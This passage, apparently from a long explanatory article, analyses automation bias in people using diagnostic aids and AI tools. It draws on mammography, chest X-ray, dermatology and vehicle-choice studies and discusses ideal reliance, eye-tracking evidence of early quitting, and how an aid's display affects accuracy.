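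These are large drops, but the radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row and had reason to expect more. If the rates held across the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced group was right on about 62% of them, less than the 70% they would have got by copying every suggestion.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the patients. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

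The physicians given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The trial had no group without AI, so it's unclear how much of this difference came from flawed advice lowering scores and how much came from error-free advice raising them.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* avoids this problem because its participants interpreted X-ray examinations both before and after seeing AI feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Students' accuracy rose by 13.0 points and fell by 9.6. If these effects didn't depend on how often the AI was wrong, it would lower the average participant's overall accuracy only if it was wrong on more than 70% of examinations, and the students' only if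 it was wrong on more than half.

### Why an ideal user follows wrong advice

Relying on an aid enough to make good decisions when it is right can lead to a low score on trials where it is wrong. In the earlier example of a person with a d' of 2 and an unbiased aid with a d' of 3, the ideal user shifts their cutoff by 1.32 in favor of the aid's answer. The table compares this user with others who make smaller or larger shifts. The shift of 0.57 is about the average that Bartlett and McCarley estimated for their volunteers in the dot experiments.

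| User's shift | Misses among targets the aid missed | Right first answers given up for wrong advice | Wrong first answers corrected by right advice | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ignores the aid) | 16% | 0% | 0% | 84.1% |
| 0.57 | 33% | 21% | 63% | 92.3% |
| 1.32 (ideal) | 62% | 55% | 94% | 94.9% |
| 2.64 (twice the ideal) | 95% | 94% | Over 99% | 93.6% |
| Copies the aid | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93.3% |

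The ideal user misses 62% of the targets that the aid misses, almost four times as many as someone working alone. When their first answer is right and the aid disagrees, they abandon their answer more than half the time. By either of the usual measures, this user shows a great deal of automation bias. The user who shifts by 0.57 looks much more independent but makes about 50% more errors, 77 in 1,000 trials compared with the ideal user's 51.

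The user has to choose a cutoff before knowing whether the aid is right. Shifting the cutoff further corrects more of the user's own errors but also makes the user accept more of the aid's errors. Because this aid is right on 93% of trials, increasing the shift corrects more errors than it adds until the shift reaches 1.32.

The ideal user also makes more of these errors as the aid improves. The same person should miss 45% of the targets that an 85% reliable aid misses, and 72% of those that a 96% reliable aid misses. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found more automation bias with consistently accurate aids than with aids of varying accuracy, and they call this effect of high accuracy paradoxical. But we would expect some increase from people who use the aids well.

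Wrong suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment more often than experienced ones, but this alone doesn't show that novices trust an aid more than they should. With the 93% reliable aid, a novice with a d' of 1 should miss 98% of the targets that the aid misses, while an expert with a d' of 3 should miss only 27%.

Physicians can appear biased toward an aid when its advice is wrong, even if they rely on it too little overall. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw the answer and sources given by an AI system called CORA and could revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 17 of the 48 cases where the physician had been right and CORA was wrong, the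 physician abandoned the right answer.

However, the physicians also rejected CORA's correct answer in 61 of the 171 cases where they had been wrong. The reported counts imply that CORA was right on 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). The aided physicians were right on 608, so copying CORA every time would have raised their accuracy by another five percentage points.

Chanda and colleagues were most concerned about the sources. When physicians thought a source supported CORA's wrong answer, they gave up their right answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support. The 15 reversals could do real harm in a clinic, but a source that seemed to support CORA's answer was also a good reason to trust that answer. When physicians saw such support and either their first answer or CORA's was right, but not both, CORA's was right in 121 of 144 cases.

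Chanda and colleagues suggest that well-calibrated users would adopt right advice and resist wrong advice at rates approaching 100%. That is possible only if users can tell right advice from wrong. The ideal user in the table adopts right advice in 94% of the relevant cases and resists wrong advice in only 45%.

### What would show over-reliance

Performing worse with an aid than without it would be stronger evidence of over-reliance. A person can always ignore an aid, so an ideal user never does worse with it than without it. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and that visual explanations did not prevent this. To rule out other causes, such as distraction, researchers also need to show that the new errors match the aid's wrong answers.

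Another sign of automation bias is that people rely on a poor aid as much as on a good one. Researchers can test for this by varying the aid's accuracy, as long as people can learn how accurate it is, for example from feedback or an honest description. They can also estimate how far the aid's advice shifts each person's cutoff for reporting a signal. If they know the person's sensitivity and how serious each type of error is, they can compare this shift with the best one.

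How harmful misses are relative to false alarms can change what counts as over-reliance. Suppose a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm in the example. An ideal user would then agree with 93% of the aid's false alarms but miss only 20% of the targets that the aid misses. Agreeing with most false alarms would be sensible, but a user who missed 62% of the targets that the aid misses would now clearly be trusting its "no" too much.

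In a study by Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. On half of the scans, the AI marked at least one aneurysm that was not there. The three least experienced readers rated the falsely marked sites as certainly clear in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The three most experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

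But the inexperienced readers also found every aneurysm with the AI, compared with 69% without it. Their specificity, the share of patients without an aneurysm whom they correctly cleared, fell from 81% to 66%, although the study was so small that this drop could be due to chance. The readers overwhelmingly thought that a missed aneurysm was worse than a false alarm, so the inexperienced ones may have been better off following the AI's marks. Two radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding they doubted, because of possible legal consequences. Such a decision would look like automation bias even though the radiologist didn't believe the AI.

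Low prevalence has the opposite effect on false alarms. If only 1% of cases contain a target and the two kinds of error are equally serious, an ideal user would accept about 2% of the aid's false alarms instead of 62%. A person who responded to alarms as they would in a balanced experiment would therefore rely on them far too much. If a miss is also 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the ideal rate returns to 62%. Researchers therefore can't judge a rate of commission errors without knowing both the prevalence of targets and how harmful each kind of error is.

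The argument so far also assumes that the user can't tell when the aid is likely to fail. Suppose that the aid performs at chance on the 10% of images that come from a new scanner and is right on 98% of the others. Its overall reliability is still 93%. A user who knows about this difference should ignore the aid on images from the new scanner and rely on it more heavily elsewhere. They would miss 33% of the targets that the aid misses and be right on 96.9% of all cases.

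A user who treated all the images alike could do no better than before, missing 62% of those targets and getting 94.9% of answers right. On images from the new scanner, this user would be right only 68% of the time, compared with 84% without the aid. This is over-reliance, but the user's high overall accuracy hides it. If an aid's failures may be clustered, researchers should therefore compare aided and unaided performance separately for each recognisable group of cases. If nobody can recognise the cluster in advance, treating all cases alike remains the best policy.

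### When people rely too much and too little

In experiments, over-reliance is clearest when the aid is poor or when people have better evidence available. Participants in the studies Meyer and Kuchar reviewed gave worthless aids too much weight, and the clinicians tested by Jabbour and colleagues became less accurate when given biased advice. The ideal user in the example accepts wrong advice because their own evidence is uncertain. The students in the NASA flight simulation didn't have that reason, because their gauges were accurate.

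Most people rely too little on an aid that is clearly better than they are, at least when they have no conclusive way to check it. This was true of participants in the dot experiments and of the dermatology physicians who would have done better by copying CORA. *AI Consilium* also describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with access to GPT-4 did not diagnose significantly better than those with conventional resources, although GPT-4 performed well on its own.

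Over-reliance on a poor aid and under-reliance on a good one can come from the same habit, such as always shifting the cutoff by 0.6 to favor the aid's answer. For a person with a d' of 2, this shift is about three times the best one with a 60% reliable aid and less than half the best one with a 96% reliable aid. With either aid, the person misses about 34% of the targets that the aid misses. This miss rate is the usual measure of automation bias, so the result would be the same for over-reliance on the poor aid and under-reliance on the good one.

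## How an aid changes where people look and when they stop

In the calculations so far, the person has a fixed sensitivity, and the aid changes only how much evidence they require before answering "target present". In a search, an aid that marks locations can also change where the person looks in an image and how soon they stop, so it can make them better at detecting some targets and worse at others.

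### Looking and stopping

People see fine detail only within a degree or two of the point they are looking at, an area about as wide as a thumb held at arm's length. To search an image, they move their eyes in quick jumps and pause after each one. After each pause, called a fixation, they can report a target, look somewhere else, or decide that there is no target and stop.

People struggle to know when to stop searching because they rarely know how much of an image they have checked. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew note in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (2024) that checking every item methodically is difficult or impossible in most searches. Drew and Williams describe an experiment in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* (2017) in which people examined a scene for three seconds and then tried to mark where they had looked. They were no more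 accurate than when they guessed where someone else had looked.

A sensible searcher continues for as long as the chance of finding a target is worth the time. Let p be the chance that the image contains a target, and s the chance that the search so far would have revealed it. If the person has found nothing:

chance that a target remains = p × (1 − s) / (1 − p × s)

Suppose a third of images contain a target, and a person has found nothing after searching an image long enough to find 60% of targets. The chance that they have overlooked one is about 17%. If only one image in 100 contains a target, the same search leaves a chance of about 0.4%, so they have much less reason to continue. A good aid that has marked nothing has a similar effect, because the chance that the image contains a target is already lower when the person starts to look.

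### Three ways to miss a target

People can miss a target because they stop searching too soon, but they can also miss one they have looked at. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes early work by Kundel and Nodine, who tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for nodules. In a search error, the radiologist never looked at the nodule. In a recognition error, they looked within 2.8° of it for less than 600 milliseconds and apparently noticed nothing unusual. In a decision error, they looked for longer but still did not report it, presumably because they judged it harmless.

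About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors. These shares vary between studies. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* states that researchers have traditionally thought the three types of error were about equally common in images of bones, breasts and lungs.

These shares limit how much an aid can achieve just by showing people where to look. Suppose radiologists find 80 of 100 cancers, and the 20 misses divide in Kundel and Nodine's proportions. The radiologists never look at six of the cancers, fail to recognise five and dismiss nine. If an aid drew their eyes to all 100 cancers but changed nothing else, they would find about 85. To find more, they would also have to recognise more of the cancers they looked at or dismiss fewer of them.

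The line between recognition and decision errors is somewhat arbitrary. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, point out that a single time limit may misclassify errors, because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. Where someone looks also doesn't reveal what they are attending to. A radiologist can look straight at a tumour while thinking about the shadow beside it, or notice a large mass from the corner of their eye and dismiss it without looking at it directly. An eye tracker would wrongly record a decision error in the first case and a search error in the second.

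### What a mark can change

An aid that marks locations can affect all three kinds of error, and it can affect marked and unmarked targets in opposite ways.

| Error | If the aid marks the target | If the aid does not mark the target |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Less likely, because the mark draws the eye | More likely, because the person stops sooner |
| Recognition | Less likely, because the person looks for longer | More likely, because the person only glances at the area |
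| Decision | Less likely, because the person requires less evidence | More likely, because the missing mark counts against a target |

People who find fewer of the targets the aid did not mark may have searched less, or they may have looked everywhere as usual but required more evidence where there was no mark, as an ideal user of a good aid would. Researchers use response times and eye movements to tell these explanations apart.

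Eye trackers shine infrared light at the eyes and use the reflections to calculate which point on the screen a person is looking at. Time to first look is how long the person's gaze takes to reach the target after the image appears. Dwell time is the total time the gaze stays on the target. Coverage is the share of the relevant area, such as the lungs, that comes within a set distance of the person's gaze.

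Coverage depends heavily on how far from the gaze researchers count the image as covered. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, counted everything within 2.5° of a fixation and found that radiologists working without AI covered 11.1% of the breast area. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, used a margin of about 1.1° around the whole path of the gaze. Their three radiologists typically covered between 47% and 68% of the lungs without an aid. These figures are not comparable, partly because the mammograms filled a much larger screen. Low coverage also doesn't mean people saw little of the image, since the radiologists who covered 11.1% of the breast area still detected 82% of the cancers.

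### Early quitting

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe published an early eye-tracking experiment in 2012 that imitated computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas in medical images. They put a red circle around a target on some trials and around something harmless on others. According to Moher and colleagues, people were more likely to miss a target when the circle marked something else, and they looked at less of the display when circles were present. But response times did not show that they had stopped searching sooner, and some images contained several circles, which makes the result harder to interpret.

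Moher and colleagues tested early quitting more directly. They had 163 people, most of them recruited online, look for a rotated T among rotated Ls behind visual noise that resembled breast tissue. Every image had 12 letters, and a third of the images contained a T. One group searched without an aid, and the other two saw circles meant to mark the T. In images with a T, the circle surrounded it 75% of the time for the group with reliable circles and 25% of the time for the other group, and otherwise surrounded an L. For both groups, a circle also surrounded an L in half of the images without a T. Participants knew that the circles could be wrong, but not how often.

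| | No circles | Unreliable circles | Reliable circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found when the circle marked the target | – | 84% | 89% |
| Targets found when the circle marked an L | – | 62% | 42% |
| All targets found | 63% | 67% | 78% |
| Average time to answer "absent" correctly, circle present | – | 4.5 s | 3.3 s |
| Average time to answer "absent" correctly, no circle present | 4.4 s | 4.4 s | 3.5 s |

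Reliable circles helped people overall, but when the circle was in the wrong place, people found only 42% of the targets, compared with 63% for people who had no circles. People with reliable circles also answered "absent" about a second sooner. Most of this speed-up occurred whether or not an image had a circle, so they had become quicker to give up in general. They gave up slightly sooner when there was a circle.

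Some of this early quitting was reasonable. In the group with reliable circles, once a person saw that the circled letter was an L, the chance of a T elsewhere was only 20%. In the group with unreliable circles, it was 43%. For people without circles, the chance that there was a T at all was 33% before they started to search. People with reliable circles therefore had good reason to search less than people without circles. People with unreliable circles should have searched more, but their search times and accuracy were about the same as those of people without circles.

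After the experiment, participants estimated how likely it was that an image contained a T when the circle marked an L. The average estimate was 23% with reliable circles and 37% with unreliable ones. Moher and colleagues give the correct answers as 12.5% and 37.5%, but those figures are shares of all images with a circle, including images where the circle marked the T. The true chance with reliable circles was 20%, so participants who had them judged the odds rather well.

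Nobody suffered if a participant overlooked a T, and Moher and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether people quit as early when more is at stake. They also did not track eye movements, so some of the misses could be decision errors, in which people saw an uncircled T but wanted more evidence than usual.

People may not be able to prevent early quitting completely. In an earlier experiment by Moher, a conspicuous item made people stop searching sooner even though it was never the target. Kunar and Watson told people to ignore the marks, which reduced the harm from wrong marks but did not eliminate it.

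### Radiologists with an aid

Gommers and colleagues tested 12 Dutch screening radiologists with 4 to 32 years of experience. The radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, both with and without AI, with at least 52 days between the two readings. The AI showed an overall risk category when a case opened, and the radiologists could click a button to see marks on suspicious areas.

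In the chest X-ray study, Matsumoto and colleagues had three radiologists read 180 images, of which 120 showed a nodule or mass. Boxes appeared on the images from the start of one session but not in the other. The researchers chose the boxes themselves to imitate an aid with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and they analysed gaze only for the 96 images on which a box correctly marked the nodule.

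| Measure | Mammograms, without and with AI | Chest X-rays, change with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 29.4 s and 30.8 s (no clear difference) | 4.9 s longer |
| Time to first look at the target | 3.4 s and 3.8 s (no clear difference) | 1.3 s shorter |
| Dwell time on the target | 4.4 s and 5.4 s | 1.3 s longer |
| Coverage | 11.1% and 9.5% of the breast | 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs |

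The results for coverage seem to conflict, since the radiologists searched less of the breast with AI but more of the lungs with boxes. Matsumoto and colleagues suggest that an aid's effect depends on the type of image and the task. The timing of the marks may also have mattered, because the boxes were visible immediately and the marks on the mammograms were not.

However, neither study randomised the order of the sessions. The mammogram readers worked without AI first, while the chest X-ray readers worked with boxes first. Both groups covered less in their second session, so familiarity with the images or boredom could fully explain the change in coverage. Dwell time is better evidence because it rose with the aid in both studies, even though the order was reversed. People therefore probably look longer at a target when an aid has marked it.

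*Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the mammogram study, sorts the radiologists' missed cancers by type of error. With AI support, missed cancers fell from 165 to 115 out of 900 readings. A miss was classed as a decision error if the radiologist had looked at the cancer for more than one second. Based on the thesis's percentages, search errors fell from about 21 to 10, recognition errors from about 50 to 24, and decision errors from about 94 to 81. The AI may therefore have helped more with noticing cancers than with judging them, although the differences in the shares of each error were not statistically significant.

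The AI also changed how the radiologists divided their time. With AI, they spent 20 seconds instead of 25 on examinations that it rated low risk, and 47 seconds instead of 37 on those rated medium-high. In *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Gommers suggests that low scores reassured the radiologists and high scores made them take a second look.

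This study could hardly have detected any harm from a narrower search, because the AI made so few serious errors that radiologists who skipped the areas it rated harmless were unlikely to miss anything. It gave 59 of the 75 cancers its highest rating, and rated four as intermediate and none as low risk. For the four intermediate cancers, the radiologists' detections fell from 22 to 19 out of 48 readings, a difference far too small to interpret.

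A reader can do worse with a less accurate aid than with none. On 12 chest X-rays that contained a nodule but no box, one of the three radiologists was right eight times without the aid and twice with it. The other two did slightly better on these images in the session with boxes. The radiologist who did worse followed the boxes most closely and was the fastest reader in both sessions, but one person's results on 12 images can't establish how common this is.

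### When the aid misses a cancer

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, chose cases that an AI had got wrong. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, the UK's national programme, read 60 mammograms without AI and again with it six weeks later. The AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers. The median reader detected 71% of these 14 cancers without AI but only 39% with it.

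This comparison is strong evidence that the AI made readers miss cancers they could otherwise have found, because the same readers judged the same images both times. It is less clear whether reduced searching caused the misses. Readers' fixation rate on these cases fell by about 6%, from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. If not looking were the only cause, they would have had to look at about 45% fewer of these cancers. They probably also required more evidence of cancer at sites where the AI had marked nothing suspicious.

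According to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Taib and colleagues attribute the missed cancers to reduced search effort and fewer pauses. But fixations per second don't show whether readers looked at the tumour. To separate search errors from decision errors, the researchers would have to report how often and for how long readers looked at each missed cancer.

Wrong marks did less harm than missing ones. Among women without cancer whose mammograms the AI had marked, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39% with AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a cancer-free examination on which the AI placed three marks, with scores of 10 to 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area for recall without AI, and only two did so with it. The low scores may have reassured readers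 about areas that had looked suspicious, raising their cutoff for recall instead of lowering it.

But marks still took time to check. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports that the median reading time was 25 seconds for cases without marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. Some of this difference may be because the images were harder, since an AI is likely to put more marks on a breast with many suspicious features.

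### Rare targets

Gommers and colleagues used a set of mammograms in which half showed cancer, and Taib and colleagues used one in which two-thirds did. In the Dutch screening programme, radiologists find cancer in about seven of every 1,000 women. The difference matters because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe and Karla Evans say in a summary that Gommers and colleagues quote.

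People miss rare targets partly because they stop searching sooner and partly because they require more evidence before reporting one. Both adjustments are sensible if a miss is no more harmful than a false alarm, but a missed cancer is usually much worse than an unnecessary recall. About one in four breast cancers in the Dutch programme goes undetected at screening. Many of these were not visible at the time, but Gommers cites estimates that 14% to 35% of cancers diagnosed between screenings had visible signs that radiologists should have caught.

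An aid makes targets more common among the examinations it marks and rarer among the others. If seven in 1,000 women have cancer, and an AI marks 90% of the cancers and 10% of the healthy examinations, only about one in 1,300 of the unmarked examinations contains cancer. Radiologists would have much less reason to search these thoroughly, so the few cancers the AI missed would be especially easy to overlook.

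If low-risk examinations were removed from radiologists' workload, cancer would still be rare in those that remained. In an editorial quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Wolfe calculates that if 0.4% of women have cancer, removing half of the examinations would raise the rate among the rest only to 0.8%. He thinks it would be interesting to know whether radiologists would behave as if cancer were much more common than 0.8%.

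Laboratory studies may underestimate early quitting in real screening. Gommers reports that the 12 radiologists knew their set contained more cancers than usual, though not how many, which gave them a reason to keep looking when the AI found nothing. People may also search more carefully when they know that a camera is recording their eyes. But radiologists in a clinic know that a miss could harm a patient, which may make them more thorough than in an experiment.

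The few experiments that combine marks with rare targets don't settle the question. Moher and colleagues describe work by Russell and Kunar, who found that marks had similar effects whether targets were common or appeared on 2% of trials. But most participants did the trials with common targets after many trials with rare ones, and may have kept the habits they had just learned.

### When a narrower search is worth it

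Searching less of an image isn't always a mistake. Gommers notes that experienced radiologists cover less of an image than inexperienced ones and still make better diagnoses. Prompting people to search more widely doesn't necessarily help, either. In six experiments with 109 people, Drew and Williams showed searchers which parts of an image they had or had not looked at. Accuracy improved in only one experiment, and Drew and Williams think that result was probably a false positive.

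A narrower search is efficient if the person would have found almost nothing in the skipped areas, but harmful if they would have found targets there that the aid missed. Finding those targets is the main reason to have a person search the image. A radiologist who looks only at the aid's marks can reject its false alarms but can't correct its misses.

Suppose that radiologists without an aid find 80 of 100 cancers. With an aid, they find 95% of the cancers it marks but only 60% of those it doesn't. If the aid marks m of the 100 cancers:

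cancers found = 0.95 × m + 0.60 × (100 − m) = 60 + 0.35 × m

This exceeds 80 only if the aid marks more than about 57 cancers. The table compares these radiologists with others who use the marks equally well but still find 80% of the unmarked cancers.

| Cancers the aid marks | Found, narrower search | Found, full search |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 74 | 86 |
| 57 | 80 | 89 |
| 75 | 86 | 91 |
| 90 | 92 | 94 |

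If the radiologists kept up a full search, even an aid that marked only 40 cancers would help them. The break-even point exists only because they neglect the unmarked cancers. With an aid that marks 90 cancers, this neglect makes them miss only two that a full search would have found, and they may never notice because they still find 12 more than they did alone.

The break-even point also depends on how people respond to an aid's accuracy. At the detection rates that Moher and colleagues measured with reliable circles, the circles would have to mark about 45% of targets to be useful. But the unreliable circles marked only 25% and did no measurable harm, because people using them did not stop searching early. A buyer therefore can't assume that detection rates measured with one aid will stay the same with a better or worse one.

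The required accuracy could also be much higher than 57%. With AI, the radiologists tested by Gommers and colleagues detected about six percentage points more of the cancers that the AI rated most suspicious. The readers tested by Taib and colleagues detected 32 points fewer of the cancers that the AI missed. If both figures held in the same clinic, the AI would have to mark about 84% of cancers for readers to detect as many with it as without it. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different readers, images and AI systems.

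The unmarked cancers may also be harder to find without an aid. Suppose the aid marks 75 of the 100 cancers, and unaided radiologists would find 87% of those 75 but only 59% of the other 25, for a total of 80. If radiologists using the aid found 60% of the unmarked cancers, they would be doing no worse on those cancers than without it.

This kind of overlap occurred in another study in Gommers's thesis, in which nine radiologists read mammograms that included many an AI had misjudged, either by giving a cancer a low score or by giving a healthy examination a high one. On these misjudged mammograms, radiologists working without AI found a randomly chosen cancer more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy examination only about 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. With AI, the figure fell to between 21% and 23%. The AI's errors therefore made the radiologists' judgments worse, but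 a full search without it would not have led them to judge most of these cases correctly.

The value of a narrower search depends on what people do with the time they save. Suppose a radiologist reads 10,000 mammograms, about a year's work in the Dutch programme, and 70 of them show cancer. With an aid that marks 90% of the cancers, the detection rates in the example imply that a narrower search would miss one or two more cancers than a full one. If the narrower search saved five seconds per mammogram, as the AI did on low-risk examinations, the radiologist would gain about 14 hours. The narrower search would be worthwhile if the radiologist used that time to find more than two other cancers, for example by studying difficult cases for longer.

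## What the aid shows, and when it shows it

People may use an aid badly because they can't interpret its ratings, don't know how accurate it is, or stop searching once they have looked at its marks. Each explanation suggests a change to the display. If people can't interpret the ratings, a clearer format should help. If the marks distract people from the rest of the image, hiding the marks until people have searched the image should help. An experiment with such a change therefore tests both the explanation and the design, as long as the researchers check whether people's answers become more accurate.

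How often people agree with an aid and how much they trust it are poor measures of whether it makes them more accurate. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, certified screeners accepted 76% of the aid's alarms, while students accepted 58%. But only the students clearly benefited from the aid, with an average d' of 1.49 with it and 1.15 without it. The screeners probably accepted more alarms because they could see more of the targets for themselves. The two groups did not clearly differ in how much they said they trusted the aid, so their trust ratings didn't show who benefited either.

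### Clearer ratings

The aid's ratings did not noticeably help people in the 2017 dot experiments, possibly because the ratings were hard to interpret. Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, tested this explanation with the same kind of task and a 93% reliable aid. In two experiments, the aid gave its answer with a raw reading, a likelihood ratio or a confidence rating. In a third, it gave its confidence in words, with or without a visual display.

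People performed about equally well with every format, and no better than some of the least efficient combination rules predict. With a likelihood ratio, the hardest part of the arithmetic is already done, so difficulty converting readings is probably not the main cause of the inefficiency. Bartlett and McCarley conclude that changing the format is unlikely to improve efficiency dramatically.

Ratings may be more useful in searches, where people can also use them to decide how long to look, as the Dutch radiologists seem to have done with the AI's risk categories. But that study only compared reading with and without AI, so its results don't separate the effect of the categories from that of the marks.

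### Telling people how accurate the aid is

People who underestimate an aid should use it better once they know its accuracy, and several governments and regulators want AI systems to be more transparent. Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024), in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, tested whether knowing an aid's accuracy helps. They recruited 645 people online to look for a simulated cancer in 200 mammograms, only 12 of which contained one. Six groups of about 100 people saw red boxes from a simulated aid that correctly marked 33%, 67% or 83% of the cancers, and three of these groups knew the figure. A seventh group of 44 people had no aid.

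Knowing the figure made people slightly worse at the task. They missed as many cancers as people who didn't know it, but they raised more false alarms, so their d' was lower. The effect accounted for about 1% of the variation in d'.

Kunar and colleagues suggest that the figure made people trust the aid too much. It was easy to misunderstand because it described only how often the aid found a cancer. The aid also put boxes on a quarter of the healthy mammograms, so most of its boxes were wrong. The table shows how few were right, and how many standard deviations higher the false alarm rate was among people who knew the figure.

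| Figure people were told | Boxes that marked a cancer | Rise in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 4 of 55 (7%) | 0.32 |
| 67% | 8 of 57 (14%) | 0.45 |
| 83% | 10 of 58 (17%) | 0.03 (no clear difference) |

The extra false alarms do not seem to have come from people mistaking the aid's hit rate for the chance that a box was right. If they had, the people told that the aid would highlight the cancer 83% of the time should have raised the most, because they would have thought a box had an 83% chance of being right when the true chance was 17%. These people raised almost no extra false alarms.

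People told that the aid found only 33% or 67% of cancers may instead have stopped using it, an explanation that Kunar and colleagues also consider and that fits the pattern better. These two groups performed about as well on every measure as the group without an aid. But people who used the 33% aid without knowing its accuracy raised fewer false alarms than the group without an aid.

Even the 33% aid was worth some attention. It put a box somewhere on eight of the 12 mammograms with a cancer but on only a quarter of the healthy ones, so the absence of a box was evidence that the image was healthy. If participants ignored the aid, they lost this evidence, and the accuracy figure did harm by causing disuse rather than excessive trust. Kunar and colleagues did not ask participants what they thought of the aid, so the experiment can't show whether this happened.

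The hit rate is also the wrong figure for choosing a cutoff. As the calculation of the best cutoff shows, a user needs to know how likely a target is after a "yes" and after a "no". Repeating the experiment with those two figures would be worthwhile.

### Showing how the aid reached its answer

A different kind of transparency had better results in Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. In each of 120 simulated missions, 193 people chose between two uninhabited vehicles by comparing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle. An aid that was either 65% or 90% reliable recommended one of the two. Everyone saw the aid's scores for both vehicles, and half also saw how it had calculated them, including which hazards on the map it had taken into account.

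When people saw the calculation, they used good recommendations correctly 94% of the time instead of 88%. Their correct decisions took 13.5 seconds on average instead of 18.0. Their trust ratings did not rise, so a researcher who measured only trust would have missed the benefit.

The figures of 94% and 88% come from a test in which participants had to both choose the recommended vehicle and recognise whether the aid's information was accurate. Some of the gain may therefore have come from people checking the information better, without changing which vehicle they chose.

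Seeing the calculation did not help people reject bad recommendations. With the 90% reliable aid, they rejected 65% of these when they saw it and 67% when they did not. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people may have examined the calculation less carefully when the aid was usually right.

The mammogram and vehicle experiments tested different kinds of information, which probably explains much of the apparent conflict between them. A general accuracy figure can help people decide how much weight to give an aid on average, but it doesn't show which answers are wrong. Seeing the aid's calculation can help users identify wrong answers if they can check it. The vehicle operators could compare the aid's numbers with the hazards on the map, while someone looking at a red box on a mammogram has no such numbers to check.

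Gegoff and colleagues' participants also found out after every mission whether the aid had been right, so they could learn its accuracy from experience. However, the two experiments differed in so many ways that we can't tell which difference mattered most. Showing mammogram readers why the software had drawn each box would be a more direct test. The explanations might still not help, since visual explanations did not protect clinicians from biased AI advice in Jabbour and colleagues' study.

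*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) used a similar vehicle task to test the effects of extra information and recommendations separately. Extra information made people faster, but it significantly improved their choice of vehicle only when the aid also recommended one. Recommendations made people faster and more accurate, but also worse at telling whether the information on the screen was correct. If an organisation relies on its staff to notice faulty data, adding recommendations may therefore cause them to miss more of it, even if their decisions improve overall.

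### The wording of a message

An aid's messages can be worded with more or less certainty, and when it finds nothing, it can either display a message or show none. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, compared four versions of a text message in experiments with 152 students in total. Each student judged 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. The aid flagged 20 of the cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images.

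Two versions showed a message only on flagged images, either "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely". The other two also showed a message on unflagged images, either "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely". Students missed the fewest cancers with the version that showed only "Cancer Present". The version of the message accounted for about 6% of the variation in misses and made no clear difference to false alarms.

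Students missed more cancers overall when every image carried a message. "Cancer Absent" gave them no more information than no message did, since about 95% of the unflagged images were healthy in every version. An ideal user would have treated the two alike. People may give more weight to an explicit "no", or search more thoroughly when they haven't been told there is nothing to find.

The case for the more definite wording is weaker. "Cancer Present" was false on 90 of the 110 images where it appeared, and radiologists who saw it every day might soon learn to discount it. Part of its advantage also depends on an odd result that Patterson and Kunar could not explain. When only flagged images carried a message, students missed more cancers with "Cancer Likely" on the screen than with no message. Each version was tested in a separate experiment, so some of the differences in results may have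 come from differences between the groups of students.

### Marking a location or only raising an alarm

Patterson and Kunar thought that people might depend less on an aid that used text messages instead of marks, because text leaves the image clear, while a mark can draw the eye away from the rest of it. But their students still raised more false alarms on healthy images that the aid had flagged, and in three of the four versions they missed more of the cancers that the aid had not flagged. Removing the marks is therefore not enough to prevent dependence on an aid. The experiments don't show whether removing them reduces dependence, because none of the students saw marks.

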